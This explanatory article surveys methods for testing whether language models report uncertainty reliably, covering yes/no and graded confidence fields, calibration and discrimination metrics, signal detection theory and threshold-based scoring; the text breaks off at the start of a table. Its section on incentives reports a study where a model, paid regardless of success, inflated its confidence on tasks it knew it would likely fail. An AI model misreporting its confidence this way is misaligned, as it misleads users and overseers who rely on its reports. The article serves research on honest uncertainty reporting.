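# Testing whether language models report their own uncertainty reliably: yes/no fields, confidence scales and free-form answers

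## What a confidence field is and what it would mean to trust one

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, tend to write in the same fluent tone whether their answers are right or wrong. Many evaluations therefore also ask the model how sure it is of its answer. A confidence field is a fixed slot in the model's output for that report. Depending on the evaluation, it takes a yes or no, one of several labels, or a number. The entry is the model's stated confidence, which researchers often call "verbalized confidence".

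Suppose the question is "In what year did the Suez Canal open?" (it opened in 1869). A model that is fairly sure of the year could report this in any of four ways:

| Format | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Binary field | Answer: 1869. Confident: yes |
| Five-label field | Answer: 1869. Confidence: high |
| 0–100 field | Answer: 1869. Confidence: 80 |
| Prose | The Suez Canal probably opened in 1869. |

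A binary field permits two values, and a multi-level field permits more, either as ordered labels or as numbers. *VIALS* (2026), a benchmark of visual interpretation in the life sciences, uses a five-level field on which 1 means "essentially guessing" and 5 means a clear interpretation with little uncertainty left. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses ten labels, each tied to a range of probabilities, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). The prose answer has no confidence field and expresses its confidence through the word "probably". This is free-form confidence, and to score it, a reader or a second model has to judge how certain the sentence sounds.

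Some tests drop the separate slot and let the model either answer or decline. This answer-or-pass format is also binary, since giving an answer amounts to reporting "sure enough". The threshold is the degree of belief above which the model answers or writes "confident", and the scoring rule can set it. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and abstaining earns 0. If a model gives its answer a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − λ(1 − p), which is above zero only if p exceeds λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of 4 points, the threshold is 0.8. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) instead proposes stating the threshold in the instructions. If neither the scoring rule nor the instructions set a threshold, a "yes" is hard to interpret because it could reflect a belief of 0.55 or 0.95,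 a problem *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) points out for plain yes/no predictions.

Evaluations also differ in when the model fills in the confidence field. It can do so in the same response as the answer, or in reply to a second request, after the answer is fixed. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, tried making the second request in a separate chat session, on the theory that people spot other people's errors more easily than their own. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that models form an internal representation of confidence while they answer, before anyone has asked for a rating, which is some evidence that the timing should matter little. The ratings can still differ considerably, as one of the cases below shows.

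### Right on average, or right about which answers

A confidence field with a wide scale can still carry almost no information. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), three commercial models marked student work and gave a 0–100 confidence rating with every mark. Each model's ratings varied little, averaging 60.1 for Claude, 87.9 for Gemini and 76.5 for GPT, with standard deviations of only 3 to 5.4 points. Claude's confidence was unrelated to the size of its marking errors, while Gemini's and GPT's errors were slightly larger when their confidence was higher. The researchers left the confidence ratings out of their analysis.

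"Trustworthy" covers several properties, and a confidence field can have one without the others. One is calibration, which is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the answers are right. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator groups answers with similar stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its share of the answers. If a model states 80% for ten answers and six are right, the gap is 20 points. If it also states 60% for ten others and six are right, that group's gap is zero and the ECE over all twenty is 10 points, or 0.10. The result depends somewhat on how the evaluator draws the groups. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang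 and colleagues, 2024) describes groups of equal width on the confidence scale, whereas other researchers use groups with equal numbers of answers.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. If a model gives 90, 80 and 60 to three right answers, and 70 and 50 to two wrong ones, the right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation. Only the order of the numbers matters, so a model could halve every confidence it states and keep the same AUROC.

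The Brier score mixes the two properties. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. An answer stated at 80% adds 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. Here are four ways a model might fill in the field for ten answers of which six are right:

| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
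|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for all ten | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 30% for the six right answers, 10% for the four wrong ones | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 100% for five right answers, 20% for the remaining right answer and the four wrong ones | 0 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

A model that is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find its mistakes. Another model with the same accuracy might state 30% when it is right and 10% when it is wrong. It is severely underconfident, yet anyone who noticed the pattern could sort its answers without error. Its Brier score is slightly worse than that of an equally accurate model that states 80% for every answer, which is a reason to look at ECE and AUROC separately.

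When Xiong and colleagues had GPT-4 reason step by step through GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it got 93.6% right and stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its ECE was 0.064, which looks excellent, but its stated confidence could not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. A very accurate model can get a low ECE just by stating high confidence every time, so its ECE means little without an AUROC alongside it.

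A model's confidence ratings can separate right answers from wrong ones and still be poorly calibrated. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek Flash 99 trivia questions and asked it in a second request how likely its answer was to be correct. These ratings reached an AUROC of 0.920 but averaged 77.6%, although 90.9% of the answers were right. The confidence that DeepSeek gave together with the answer was far better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.029 against 0.133 for the later ratings. Models can also be overconfident. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) examined a model that predicts world events and found that forecasts stated at 93% came true 70% of the time, and those stated at 75% only 44% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.758.

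Poor calibration is the easier fault to fix. An evaluator with enough past results can learn to treat that forecaster's 93 as a 70, provided the new questions resemble the old ones. This correction doesn't help with a model that always reports 100, because its right and wrong answers get the same score.

### Faithfulness and the signals inside the model

Calibration and discrimination measure how well the field matches the correctness of the answers. Faithfulness is agreement between the stated confidence and the model's internal signals, whether or not the answer is right. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) makes the same distinction for hedges in prose. Internal signals are measures of uncertainty that researchers take from the model without asking it how confident it is, and there are three main kinds.

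Token probabilities are the most direct measure of a model's confidence. A model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a probability and then picking one. On a multiple-choice question, an evaluator can therefore look up the probability the model gave to the letter "B". *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that, in four models answering without extended reasoning, these probabilities separated right from wrong answers better (AUROC 0.62 to 0.80) than a ten-label field (0.53 to 0.65) or a 0–100 field (0.51 to 0.68). Token probabilities are harder to use for longer answers because they apply to words rather than claims. Xiong and colleagues give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", which is false even though each word follows naturally from the last. A true claim can also have a low probability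 in any one wording because there are many ways to phrase it.

Measuring agreement among repeated answers avoids part of this. The evaluator asks the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model picks its words, and counts how often the same answer comes back. For GPT-3.5 on the school mathematics problems, Xiong and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.927 from agreement among five answers, compared with 0.548 from a single stated confidence.

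The remaining kind is a classifier trained on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Researchers collect activations from many answers, mark which answers were right, and train a small classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones. The classifier for the forecasting model discriminated no better than the model's own stated probabilities, with an AUROC of 0.756, but it was much better calibrated (ECE 0.044 against 0.093).

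These signals can disagree, so a model can only be called faithful to a particular signal. None of them guarantees that an answer is correct. When Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek answer each trivia question three more times, it repeated four of its nine wrong answers all three times. If a model stated 95% confidence in one of those answers, its confidence would match how consistently it gave the answer, but the answer would still be wrong.

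A model can also be calibrated without being faithful. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, observe that a model could be calibrated by imitating a well-calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs. Its numbers would match the facts as long as the imitation suited the questions, but they would carry no information about the model's own state. The more common complaint is that the model has useful information that the field does not convey. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models encode well-calibrated information about their accuracy along one direction in their activations, while stated confidence lies along another, almost at right angles to it. Li and colleagues distinguish a failure of self-knowledge, where the model lacks this information, from a failure of self-expression,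 where it has the information but does not convey it. An evaluator cannot tell from a bad ECE alone which failure has occurred.

### Honesty when confidence pays

A model might also have an accurate estimate but report a different one because it is rewarded for doing so. Honesty under incentives means that the model does not misreport its confidence even when misreporting would be rewarded.

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, built a test in which a failure of this kind cannot be explained as a mistake. A user either does a task alone, at some cost, or pays a smaller fee to hand it to an AI agent, which may fail. The agent knows its chance of success and reports high or low confidence, in effect a binary field. It collects the fee whether or not it succeeds. Honest reporting is not stable in this game. If users took every high report to be sincere, they would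 attribute failures to bad luck, and the agent could inflate its reports without penalty.

The researchers then gave the agent's role to a language model and told it the true probability of success for each task. It reported high confidence on 98% of the tasks it would probably complete and on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. Because the model had been given the true probabilities, poor self-knowledge can't explain the second figure.

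In a second experiment, the model used a continuous scale to rate its confidence in its answers to real multiple-choice mathematics questions. Outside the game, its stated confidence averaged 82.2% and it got 72.6% right, so it was overconfident by 9.6 points even without a fee. Inside the game, the gap doubled to 19.2 points. Its confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well, as the average difference between them fell from 28.5 points to 13.9. These figures come from one model in a game that gave it an incentive to look confident, and they do not show how often models in ordinary use face such an incentive or respond to it. They do show that good calibration in a neutral test does not guarantee good calibration where confidence is rewarded.

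### How researchers came to ask models for a number

The practice dates largely from 2022. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems to print an answer and then its confidence, either as a percentage or as one of five words. They set the target confidence to GPT-3's accuracy on problems of that type. On unfamiliar questions with several correct answers, the stated percentages had a Brier score of 0.220 (lower is better), against 0.374 for token probabilities and 0.341 for a fixed guess. On multiplication and division, the percentages did no better than the fixed guess (0.155 against 0.153), and token probabilities scored better than both.

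Two months later, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) reported on models judging their own answers in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The researchers showed a model a question and an answer it had produced, asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false, and recorded the probability the model gave to "(A)", which they called P(True). This probability gives an evaluator more information than the yes/no reply alone. When their largest model gave an answer a P(True) above 50%, that answer was far more likely to be right than the model's answers in general. The probabilities were poorly calibrated, though, until the prompt included worked examples. The team also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they knew the answer. They first had the models write this prediction as a percentage, saw no major gains in early experiments, and switched to a classifier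 attached to the network.

Most of that work used models that had not gone through the training on human feedback that turns a raw model into a chatbot. After such training, the token probabilities looked badly calibrated, and companies often did not let outsiders see them. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that asking these models for a number often gave better-calibrated confidence than their token probabilities did. Xiong and colleagues tried the same approach on five models and got less encouraging results. The models mostly gave numbers between 80 and 100, usually in multiples of five, and GPT-4, the best of the five, averaged an AUROC of only 0.627 over eight datasets.

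Newer models can do much better, at least on short factual questions. When models gave their confidence together with the answer, Meyer and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5, but each model made fewer than ten errors, so these estimates are rough. In the same study, rewording the request or asking for the chance of being wrong moved 4% to 9% of the ratings across a threshold of 0.8, with the answers unchanged.

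## What a yes/no answer can reveal in principle

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and fills in a binary field each time. It gets 700 answers right, and it marks 700 answers "yes" and 300 "no":

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident: yes | 595 | 105 | 700 |
| Confident: no | 105 | 195 | 300 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Psychologists use the same table to study how well people judge their own performance. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) uses it as the starting point for every measure it reviews.

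The columns show that the model wrote "yes" beside 595 of its 700 right answers (85%) and 105 of its 300 wrong ones (35%). From the rows, a reader can see how often an answer with each mark is right, which is 85% of the time for "yes" and 35% for "no". The column and row percentages match only because this example has as many "yes" marks as right answers.

We can compute the AUROC from the columns. If we draw one right and one wrong answer at random, the probability that the right one is marked "yes" and the wrong one "no" is 0.85 × 0.65, or about 0.55. The probability that both get the same mark is 0.85 × 0.35 + 0.15 × 0.65, or about 0.40. Ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.75. For any binary field, the AUROC is (1 + H − F)/2, where H is the share of right answers marked "yes" and F is the share of wrong answers marked "yes".

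### Different beliefs, same table

Calibration compares stated probabilities with how often the answers are right, but a "yes" is not a probability. Two hypothetical models both write "yes" whenever their belief in an answer exceeds 0.5. Model A has a belief of 0.85 in each of the 700 answers it marks "yes" and 0.35 in each of the other 300. These beliefs match the accuracy in each row of the table above, so its ECE is 0. Model B has beliefs of 0.99 and 0.49 in the same two groups. It overestimates its accuracy by 14 points in both, so its ECE is 0.14. Both models produce the same table, and more questions of the same kind would not distinguish them.

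*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) makes the general point that a score that depends on a single threshold cannot distinguish forecasts on the same side of it. In the example, the beliefs behind the "yes" answers could lie anywhere from 0.5 to 1, and those behind the "no" answers from 0 to 0.5. Even if all the beliefs within each group were equal, the model's ECE could be anything from 0 to 0.35.

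An evaluator could still calculate an expected calibration error (ECE) by treating "yes" as 100% and "no" as 0%. It would be 0.21 for both models, but that figure is an artefact of the convention, which penalises model A for not being certain.

An evaluator who knows the threshold can at least use the table to detect some miscalibration. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, set out a two-sided test for models that answer or decline to answer at a threshold t. The answers the model gives should be right more than t of the time, and the answers it withholds should be ones that would have been right less than t of the time. Our table passes this test for any threshold between 0.35 and 0.85, so passing is only weak evidence of calibration. Failing is more informative, since if the instructions had set the threshold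 at 0.9, 85% accuracy among the "yes" answers would mean that the model was overconfident or had ignored the instruction.

A binary field beside the answer also has an advantage over the answer-or-pass format, because it supplies all four counts in the table at once. When a model passes, the evaluator does not see what it would have answered and has to ask again to fill in the bottom row.

### Caution and knowledge

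When nobody has stated a threshold, the table depends on both how well the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones and how sure it has to be before it writes "yes". Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint stimuli, can separate the two.

Signal detection theory assumes that each answer has some amount of evidence in its favour, which the evaluator cannot see. In the simplest version, the evidence for wrong answers follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and the evidence for right answers follows another of the same width with a higher centre. The model writes "yes" when the evidence exceeds a cut-off. The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, measures how well the evidence separates right answers from wrong ones, while a more cautious model has a higher cut-off.

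We can calculate both quantities from our table. The cut-off is 0.385 standard deviations above the centre of the wrong-answer curve, because 35% of wrong answers exceed it. It is 1.036 standard deviations below the centre of the right-answer curve, because 85% of right answers exceed it. The two centres are therefore about 1.42 standard deviations apart. If the evaluator could see the evidence itself, its AUROC would be Φ(1.42/√2), or about 0.84. Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The yes/no field reaches only 0.75 because it reduces the evidence to two values.

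Now leave the answers and the evidence alone and move only the cut-off:

| Cut-off | Belief at the cut-off, if calibrated | Marked "yes" | Right among "yes" | Right among "no" | AUROC of the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.29 | 89% | 76% | 17% | 0.64 |
| Original | 0.59 | 70% | 85% | 35% | 0.75 |
| Strict | 0.84 | 42% | 93% | 54% | 0.73 |

With the strict cut-off, about 93% of the confident answers are right, but the model also marks 311 right answers "no". Its knowledge is the same as before, so the 93% reflects greater caution, which a reader who saw only that figure would mistake for greater reliability. The field's AUROC also changes with the cut-off, although the underlying AUROC stays at 0.84. Under these assumptions, no cut-off would raise the field's AUROC above about 0.76.

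Two models' yes/no fields can also have the same AUROC when one model is better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose another model writes "yes" beside 55% of its right answers and 5% of its wrong ones. Its field has an AUROC of 0.75 too, but the same calculation gives a separation of 1.77 and an underlying AUROC of 0.89.

The correlation between "yes" and being right also depends on the cut-off, falling from 0.50 with the original one to 0.42 with the strict one. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of a person who can tell good performance from bad but is too shy ever to report high confidence. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* points out that people can choose to use the high or low end of a confidence scale, so a measure of ability should not depend on that choice. The wording of a prompt could plausibly shift a model's cut-off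 too.

The figures of 1.42 and 0.84 depend on assuming two bell curves of equal width, which Fleming and Lau consider highly problematic for this kind of data. They cite mathematical work showing that if the evidence behind a person's original decision fits this assumption, the evidence that separates their right decisions from their wrong ones does not.

Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, checked the assumption on four small language models, using the average log-probability of the tokens in each answer as the evidence. If both curves are normal, converting H and F to positions on a standard bell curve and plotting them for many cut-offs gives a straight line whose slope is the ratio of the two widths. The lines were almost perfectly straight, but on trivia questions their slopes ranged from 0.78 to 1.18, whereas equal widths would give a slope of 1. In our example, those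 slopes would put the underlying AUROC at 0.85 or 0.83, so that estimate is fairly robust. The forecast for the strict cut-off is less robust, because a cut-off that lets through 10% of wrong answers would mark 47% or 37% of all answers "yes", instead of 42%.

If we make the weaker assumption that answers with more evidence behind them are never less likely to be right, the table places the underlying AUROC between 0.75 and about 0.90. *A Note on ROC Analysis and Non-Parametric Estimate of Sensitivity* (Zhang and Mueller, 2005) gives an estimate that doesn't need bell curves. For a table like ours, the code in MRC CBU's *Using R to compute A (aprime) and b diagnostics* calculates it as 0.75 + (H − F)/4 − F(1 − H), which comes to 0.82, the middle of that range. A gap of a few points between two models' binary fields could therefore come entirely from their thresholds.

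All of this also assumes that the answers were graded correctly. An earlier paper, *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026), concluded that Mistral 7B separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than Llama 3 8B did (1.97 against 1.39 on a version of the separation measure that allows unequal widths), while using a more lenient cut-off. The automatic grader turned out to reject many correct answers that came inside longer sentences. It had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* uses corrected grades and gives Mistral 1.12 and Llama 1.35.

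### Stating the threshold

The obvious remedy is to tell the model which confidence threshold to use and to score it accordingly. If a right answer earns 1 point and passing earns 0, a threshold of t calls for a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, the rule that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes for benchmarks. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that an answer with a probability q of being right then has an expected score of (q − t)/(1 − t), which is positive only when q exceeds t.

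Multiplying every score by 1 − t makes the scores easier to work with and doesn't change the decision. A right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t, passing still earns 0, and the expected score from answering is q − t. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) score models this way in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* At a threshold of 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85.

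Stating a threshold t gives "yes" a definite meaning, and the evaluator can change the threshold to learn more. This is enough to distinguish models A and B. The loss on a question is the shortfall from the best score available in hindsight. It is zero if the model answers correctly or withholds a wrong answer, 1 − t if it withholds a correct answer, and t if it answers wrongly.

| Stated threshold | Model A (beliefs 0.85 and 0.35) | Model B (beliefs 0.99 and 0.49) |
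|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | answers 700, average loss 0.105 | answers 1,000, average loss 0.120 |
| 0.5 | answers 700, average loss 0.105 | answers 700, average loss 0.105 |
| 0.9 | answers none, average loss 0.070 | answers 700, average loss 0.105 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the models are indistinguishable. At 0.9, model A correctly passes on every question, because even its better answers are right only 85% of the time. Model B keeps answering and does worse because it is overconfident.

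Repeating a question at several thresholds lets a yes/no field measure degrees of belief. If a model answers at every threshold up to 0.7 and passes at 0.8 and 0.9, its belief lies between 0.7 and 0.8. An evaluator who halves the remaining range each time can narrow the belief to within one percentage point in seven requests. Repetition can also reveal inconsistency, since no single belief can explain why a model passes at 0.6 and then answers the same question at 0.8.

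He and colleagues apply the same idea to a whole set of questions. They record how often a model passes at each threshold from 0 to 0.9 and take the differences between adjacent thresholds. If the model passes on 30% of questions at 0.5 and on 42% at 0.6, then 12% of its beliefs fall between 0.5 and 0.6. They treat the resulting profile as a summary of the model's overall behaviour and do not assume that the model has one fixed confidence for each question.

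Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* that an evaluator can make one request per question instead of seven by using different thresholds for different questions. Suppose one random batch of questions gets a threshold of 0.6 and another gets 0.7. The difference between their "yes" rates estimates the share of beliefs between 0.6 and 0.7. The difference between the shares of questions with both a "yes" and a right answer estimates how many of those beliefs belong to right answers. Comparing these two estimates across the whole scale gives the calibration error.

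An evaluator who sees only yes/no answers needs a much larger sample than one who sees the probabilities. Going by the convergence rates that Plaud and colleagues derive, cutting the mean squared error of the estimate to a tenth takes about 316 times as many questions with yes/no answers, compared with about 32 times as many with the probabilities.

When Plaud and colleagues applied the method to language models, they set the threshold through a programming setting rather than stating it in the prompt. The setting adds a constant to the model's score for one output token, so that its one-word reply switches at the chosen probability. This works whether or not the model understands thresholds, but it measures the calibration of the token probabilities, which are an internal signal, rather than the calibration of anything the model reports about itself.

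### From thresholds to the Brier score

Averaging the losses over thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1 gives exactly half the Brier score. If the model has belief p in an answer and the answer is right, it loses 1 − t at every threshold t above p, where it passes, and nothing below. The average is (1 − p)²/2. If the answer is wrong, the model loses t at every threshold below p, and the average is p²/2. For example, an answer held at 0.8 has an average loss of 0.02 if it is right and 0.32 if it is wrong. Over all thresholds, model A's average loss is 0.079 and model B's is 0.089.

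*Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces this result to work by Shuford and colleagues in 1966, which Schervish generalised in 1989. It means that a yes/no field with one stated threshold tests only a small part of what the Brier score tests. It also means that evaluators can draw a random threshold for each question, collect one yes/no reply, and double the average loss to get an unbiased estimate of the Brier score. Plaud and colleagues prove that the random thresholds add at most 1/3 to the variance per question. With 1,000 questions, that raises the standard error by no more than 0.018.

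The thresholds need not count equally. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) develops a version for medical risk predictions that gives more weight to the thresholds that matter in the clinic. Weights that rise steeply towards 0 and 1 produce the logarithmic score, in which the penalty for a confident error has no upper limit. As long as every threshold has some weight, a model maximises its expected score only by reporting its true belief. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows this for the rewards used to train language models.

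The Brier score measures only the quality of the confidence, but a user who receives an answer with a confidence has to decide whether to rely on the answer. In *ECUASn*, Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026) build a family of metrics around that decision. Relying on a right answer carries no penalty, relying on a wrong one carries a penalty of 1, and rejecting an answer carries a fixed penalty γ. A rational user rejects an answer when its chance of being wrong exceeds γ. The metric averages the user's penalties over all values of γ, with weights controlled by the parameter n. For open-ended questions with very many possible answers, the formula for n = 1 reduces to the error rate plus the Brier score. Wu and colleagues derived an equivalent formula by averaging a version of the answer-or-pass rule over evenly spread thresholds. Their training reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong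 one, minus the Brier score.

The choice of weights can change which confidence measure scores better. Estienne and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 455 trivia questions with hand-checked grades. With n = 1, the model's stated confidence scored slightly better than the probability of its answer's tokens (0.113 against 0.121; lower is better). With n = 0, which penalises confident mistakes far more heavily, the stated confidence scored much worse (0.503 against 0.213). A binary field at one threshold gives the score for only one value of γ, so it cannot reveal this reversal.

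### Whether models follow the payoffs

Stating the threshold makes a yes/no answer more informative only if the model interprets the payoffs correctly and responds to them consistently. Otherwise, a "yes" at a stated threshold of 0.9 reveals no more than a "yes" with no threshold.

Several models have failed this test badly. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* varied the stated penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points, which raises the confidence needed to justify answering from 0.09 to 0.99, but the models passed about as rarely at 100 points as at 0.1. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 0.67 when penalties were 10 points or more. At those penalties it should pass whenever its confidence is below about 0.91, yet its decisions agreed with its stated confidence only 26% of the time. An evaluator who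 inferred its beliefs from its willingness to answer would have concluded that it was nearly certain of almost everything. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. When the researchers instead made the decisions for GPT-5-mini by comparing its stated confidence with the threshold, its average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, improved from −0.54 to −0.09, so the model had useful information about its uncertainty that it had not acted on.

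Other models respond only partially to a stated threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* found that Gemma 27B, with no threshold in its instructions, was as likely to pass as to answer when its confidence, measured from token probabilities, was 38.6%. When the instructions stated a threshold, the model adjusted, but it gave its own confidence too little weight. A one-point rise in confidence offset only a 0.66-point rise in the threshold. Its effective threshold therefore differed from the stated one, and an evaluator who assumed they were the same would misread the model's beliefs.

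Training can help, although early attempts did not. Wu et al. trained a model on thresholds stated in the prompt, but it declined to answer at about the same rate whatever the threshold. He et al. traced the failure to the training algorithm, which compares several responses to each question and divides their scores by the spread of those scores. When a group of responses contains only two different scores, as most mixed groups did, this division cancels the size of the penalty, so a threshold of 0.9 has the same effect on training as a threshold of 0.1.

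After He and colleagues removed that step and adjusted the scale of the rewards, a model with 4 billion parameters did respond to the stated threshold. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions the model declined to answer rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model was clearly following the instruction, but its 81% accuracy at a threshold of 0.9 still fails the two-sided test.

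A model that follows the payoffs perfectly still needs a good estimate of its probability of success, and Terven and colleagues note that the payoff rule provides an incentive but does not ensure that the model has this estimate. They trained a separate component to decide which of a model's answers to release. On trivia questions like those in its training data, the component released more answers than a simpler filter (30.9% against 20.2%), and a smaller share of them were wrong (14.5% against 23.0%). On a second dataset, its average score was below zero, which is worse than passing on every question.

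### What the table does establish

The two-by-two table shows whether answers marked "no" are wrong more often than those marked "yes", and by how much, without any assumption about thresholds, bell curves or payoffs. In the example, 65% of the "no" answers are wrong, against 15% of the "yes" answers. The gap is 50 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 6 points. That margin depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. If only 20 of the 1,000 answers were marked "no", the error rate in that group would be uncertain by about 21 points either way, and if the model wrote "yes" every time, there would be nothing to compare.

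The gap describes one model, at whatever threshold it used, on one set of questions, so it is a poor basis for ranking models. Thresholds can differ between models, and Estienne and colleagues point out that two models with different answers also make different mistakes. Comparing how well each model's confidence detects its own mistakes is like comparing two detectors on different datasets. The model with the higher AUROC may just have made errors that were easier to detect.

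Someone using that one model on similar questions can use the gap to decide which answers to check. Checking the 300 "no" answers would uncover 195 of the 300 errors, while checking 300 answers at random would uncover about 90. The field can also help a user who can only accept or reject answers. Suppose an accepted error carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection carries a penalty of 0.3. Accepting all 1,000 answers gives a total penalty of 300, and so does rejecting them all. Accepting the "yes" answers and rejecting the "no" answers gives 105 + 90 = 195. Following the field has the lowest total penalty of these three policies as long as the penalty for a rejection is between 0.15 and 0.65, which are the error rates of the "yes" and "no" groups in the table.

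## How many levels a confidence field needs

The simplest yes/no field is a self-check, in which the model answers a question and then marks that answer as correct or incorrect. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, reports that a small open-weight model did badly at this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The model marked 89.7% of its answers as true, but only 41.9% were correct, and the AUROC was 0.427.

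The model's lenient threshold may explain some of this. Liu does not specify whether the AUROC comes from the written replies. If it does, a model that says "True" so often could not have scored above about 0.6, even if every answer it marked "False" had been wrong. But a lenient threshold cannot bring the AUROC below 0.5. A score that low means the model endorsed its wrong answers more readily than its right ones, which is plausible when the errors are popular misconceptions. The AUROC was 0.399 on FreshQA, which asks about facts that change over time, and 0.608 on school mathematics. A measure of how widely the model spread its token probabilities while answering did better on all three sets (0.599, 0.657 and 0.724). The TruthfulQA figures are rough, because two automatic graders put the share of right answers at 25.9% and 54.6%.

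### The probability behind the "yes"

If the provider exposes token probabilities, an evaluator can get a continuous score without changing the yes/no question by using the probability of "Yes", as in Kadavath and colleagues' P(True). Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, ask the model whether its answer is correct and divide the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If the model gives 0.6 to "Yes", 0.2 to "No" and 0.2 to other tokens, the score is 0.75. The division makes a large difference for some models. With Gemma 3 4B on trivia questions, it raised the AUROC from 0.520 to 0.775.

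The ratio's AUROC ranged from 0.686 to 0.863 across five open-weight models, tested on school mathematics and on trivia with and without supporting documents. The ratio was much less reliable as a probability, with an ECE between 0.181 and 0.411 on trivia without documents.

A model's confidence scores can also cluster near the two ends of a continuous scale. Xie and colleagues had Qwen3-4B look up documents before answering whenever its confidence score fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the look-up rate only from 25.0% to 30.6%, so fewer than 6% of the scores lay between the two thresholds. After supervised training on the same kinds of task, the same change increased the rate from 1.6% to 83.5%.

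The probability of "Yes" is internal to the model, so it can help an evaluator or a system with access to it, but not a user who sees only the word "Yes".

### What extra levels could add

The other way to get gradation is to offer the model more values. The bell-curve example from the previous section, in which the underlying evidence has an AUROC of 0.84, gives a rough idea of what this could gain. Suppose the model divides its evidence into levels as efficiently as possible:

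| Levels in the field | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.83 |
| Unlimited | 0.84 |

Adding a third level recovers more than half of what the binary field loses, and going beyond five levels adds little. Calibration needs somewhat finer steps. On a 0–5 scale, a model that believes it has a 90% chance of being right must write 4 or 5, which an evaluator will read as 80% or 100%. The rounding error can reach 10 percentage points on that scale, 5 on a 0–10 scale and 2.5 on a 0–20 scale.

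All this assumes that the model makes full use of the levels it has.

### A hundred and one values, mostly three in use

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested how models use different scales. They gave six models 1,000 questions from MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects), 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. Each model answered and then gave a whole number for its confidence. The instructions defined the bottom of the scale as no confidence at all and the top as absolute certainty. On the usual 0–100 scale, the replies clustered heavily:

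| Model | Most common value | Share of replies | Share of top three values | Distinct values used |
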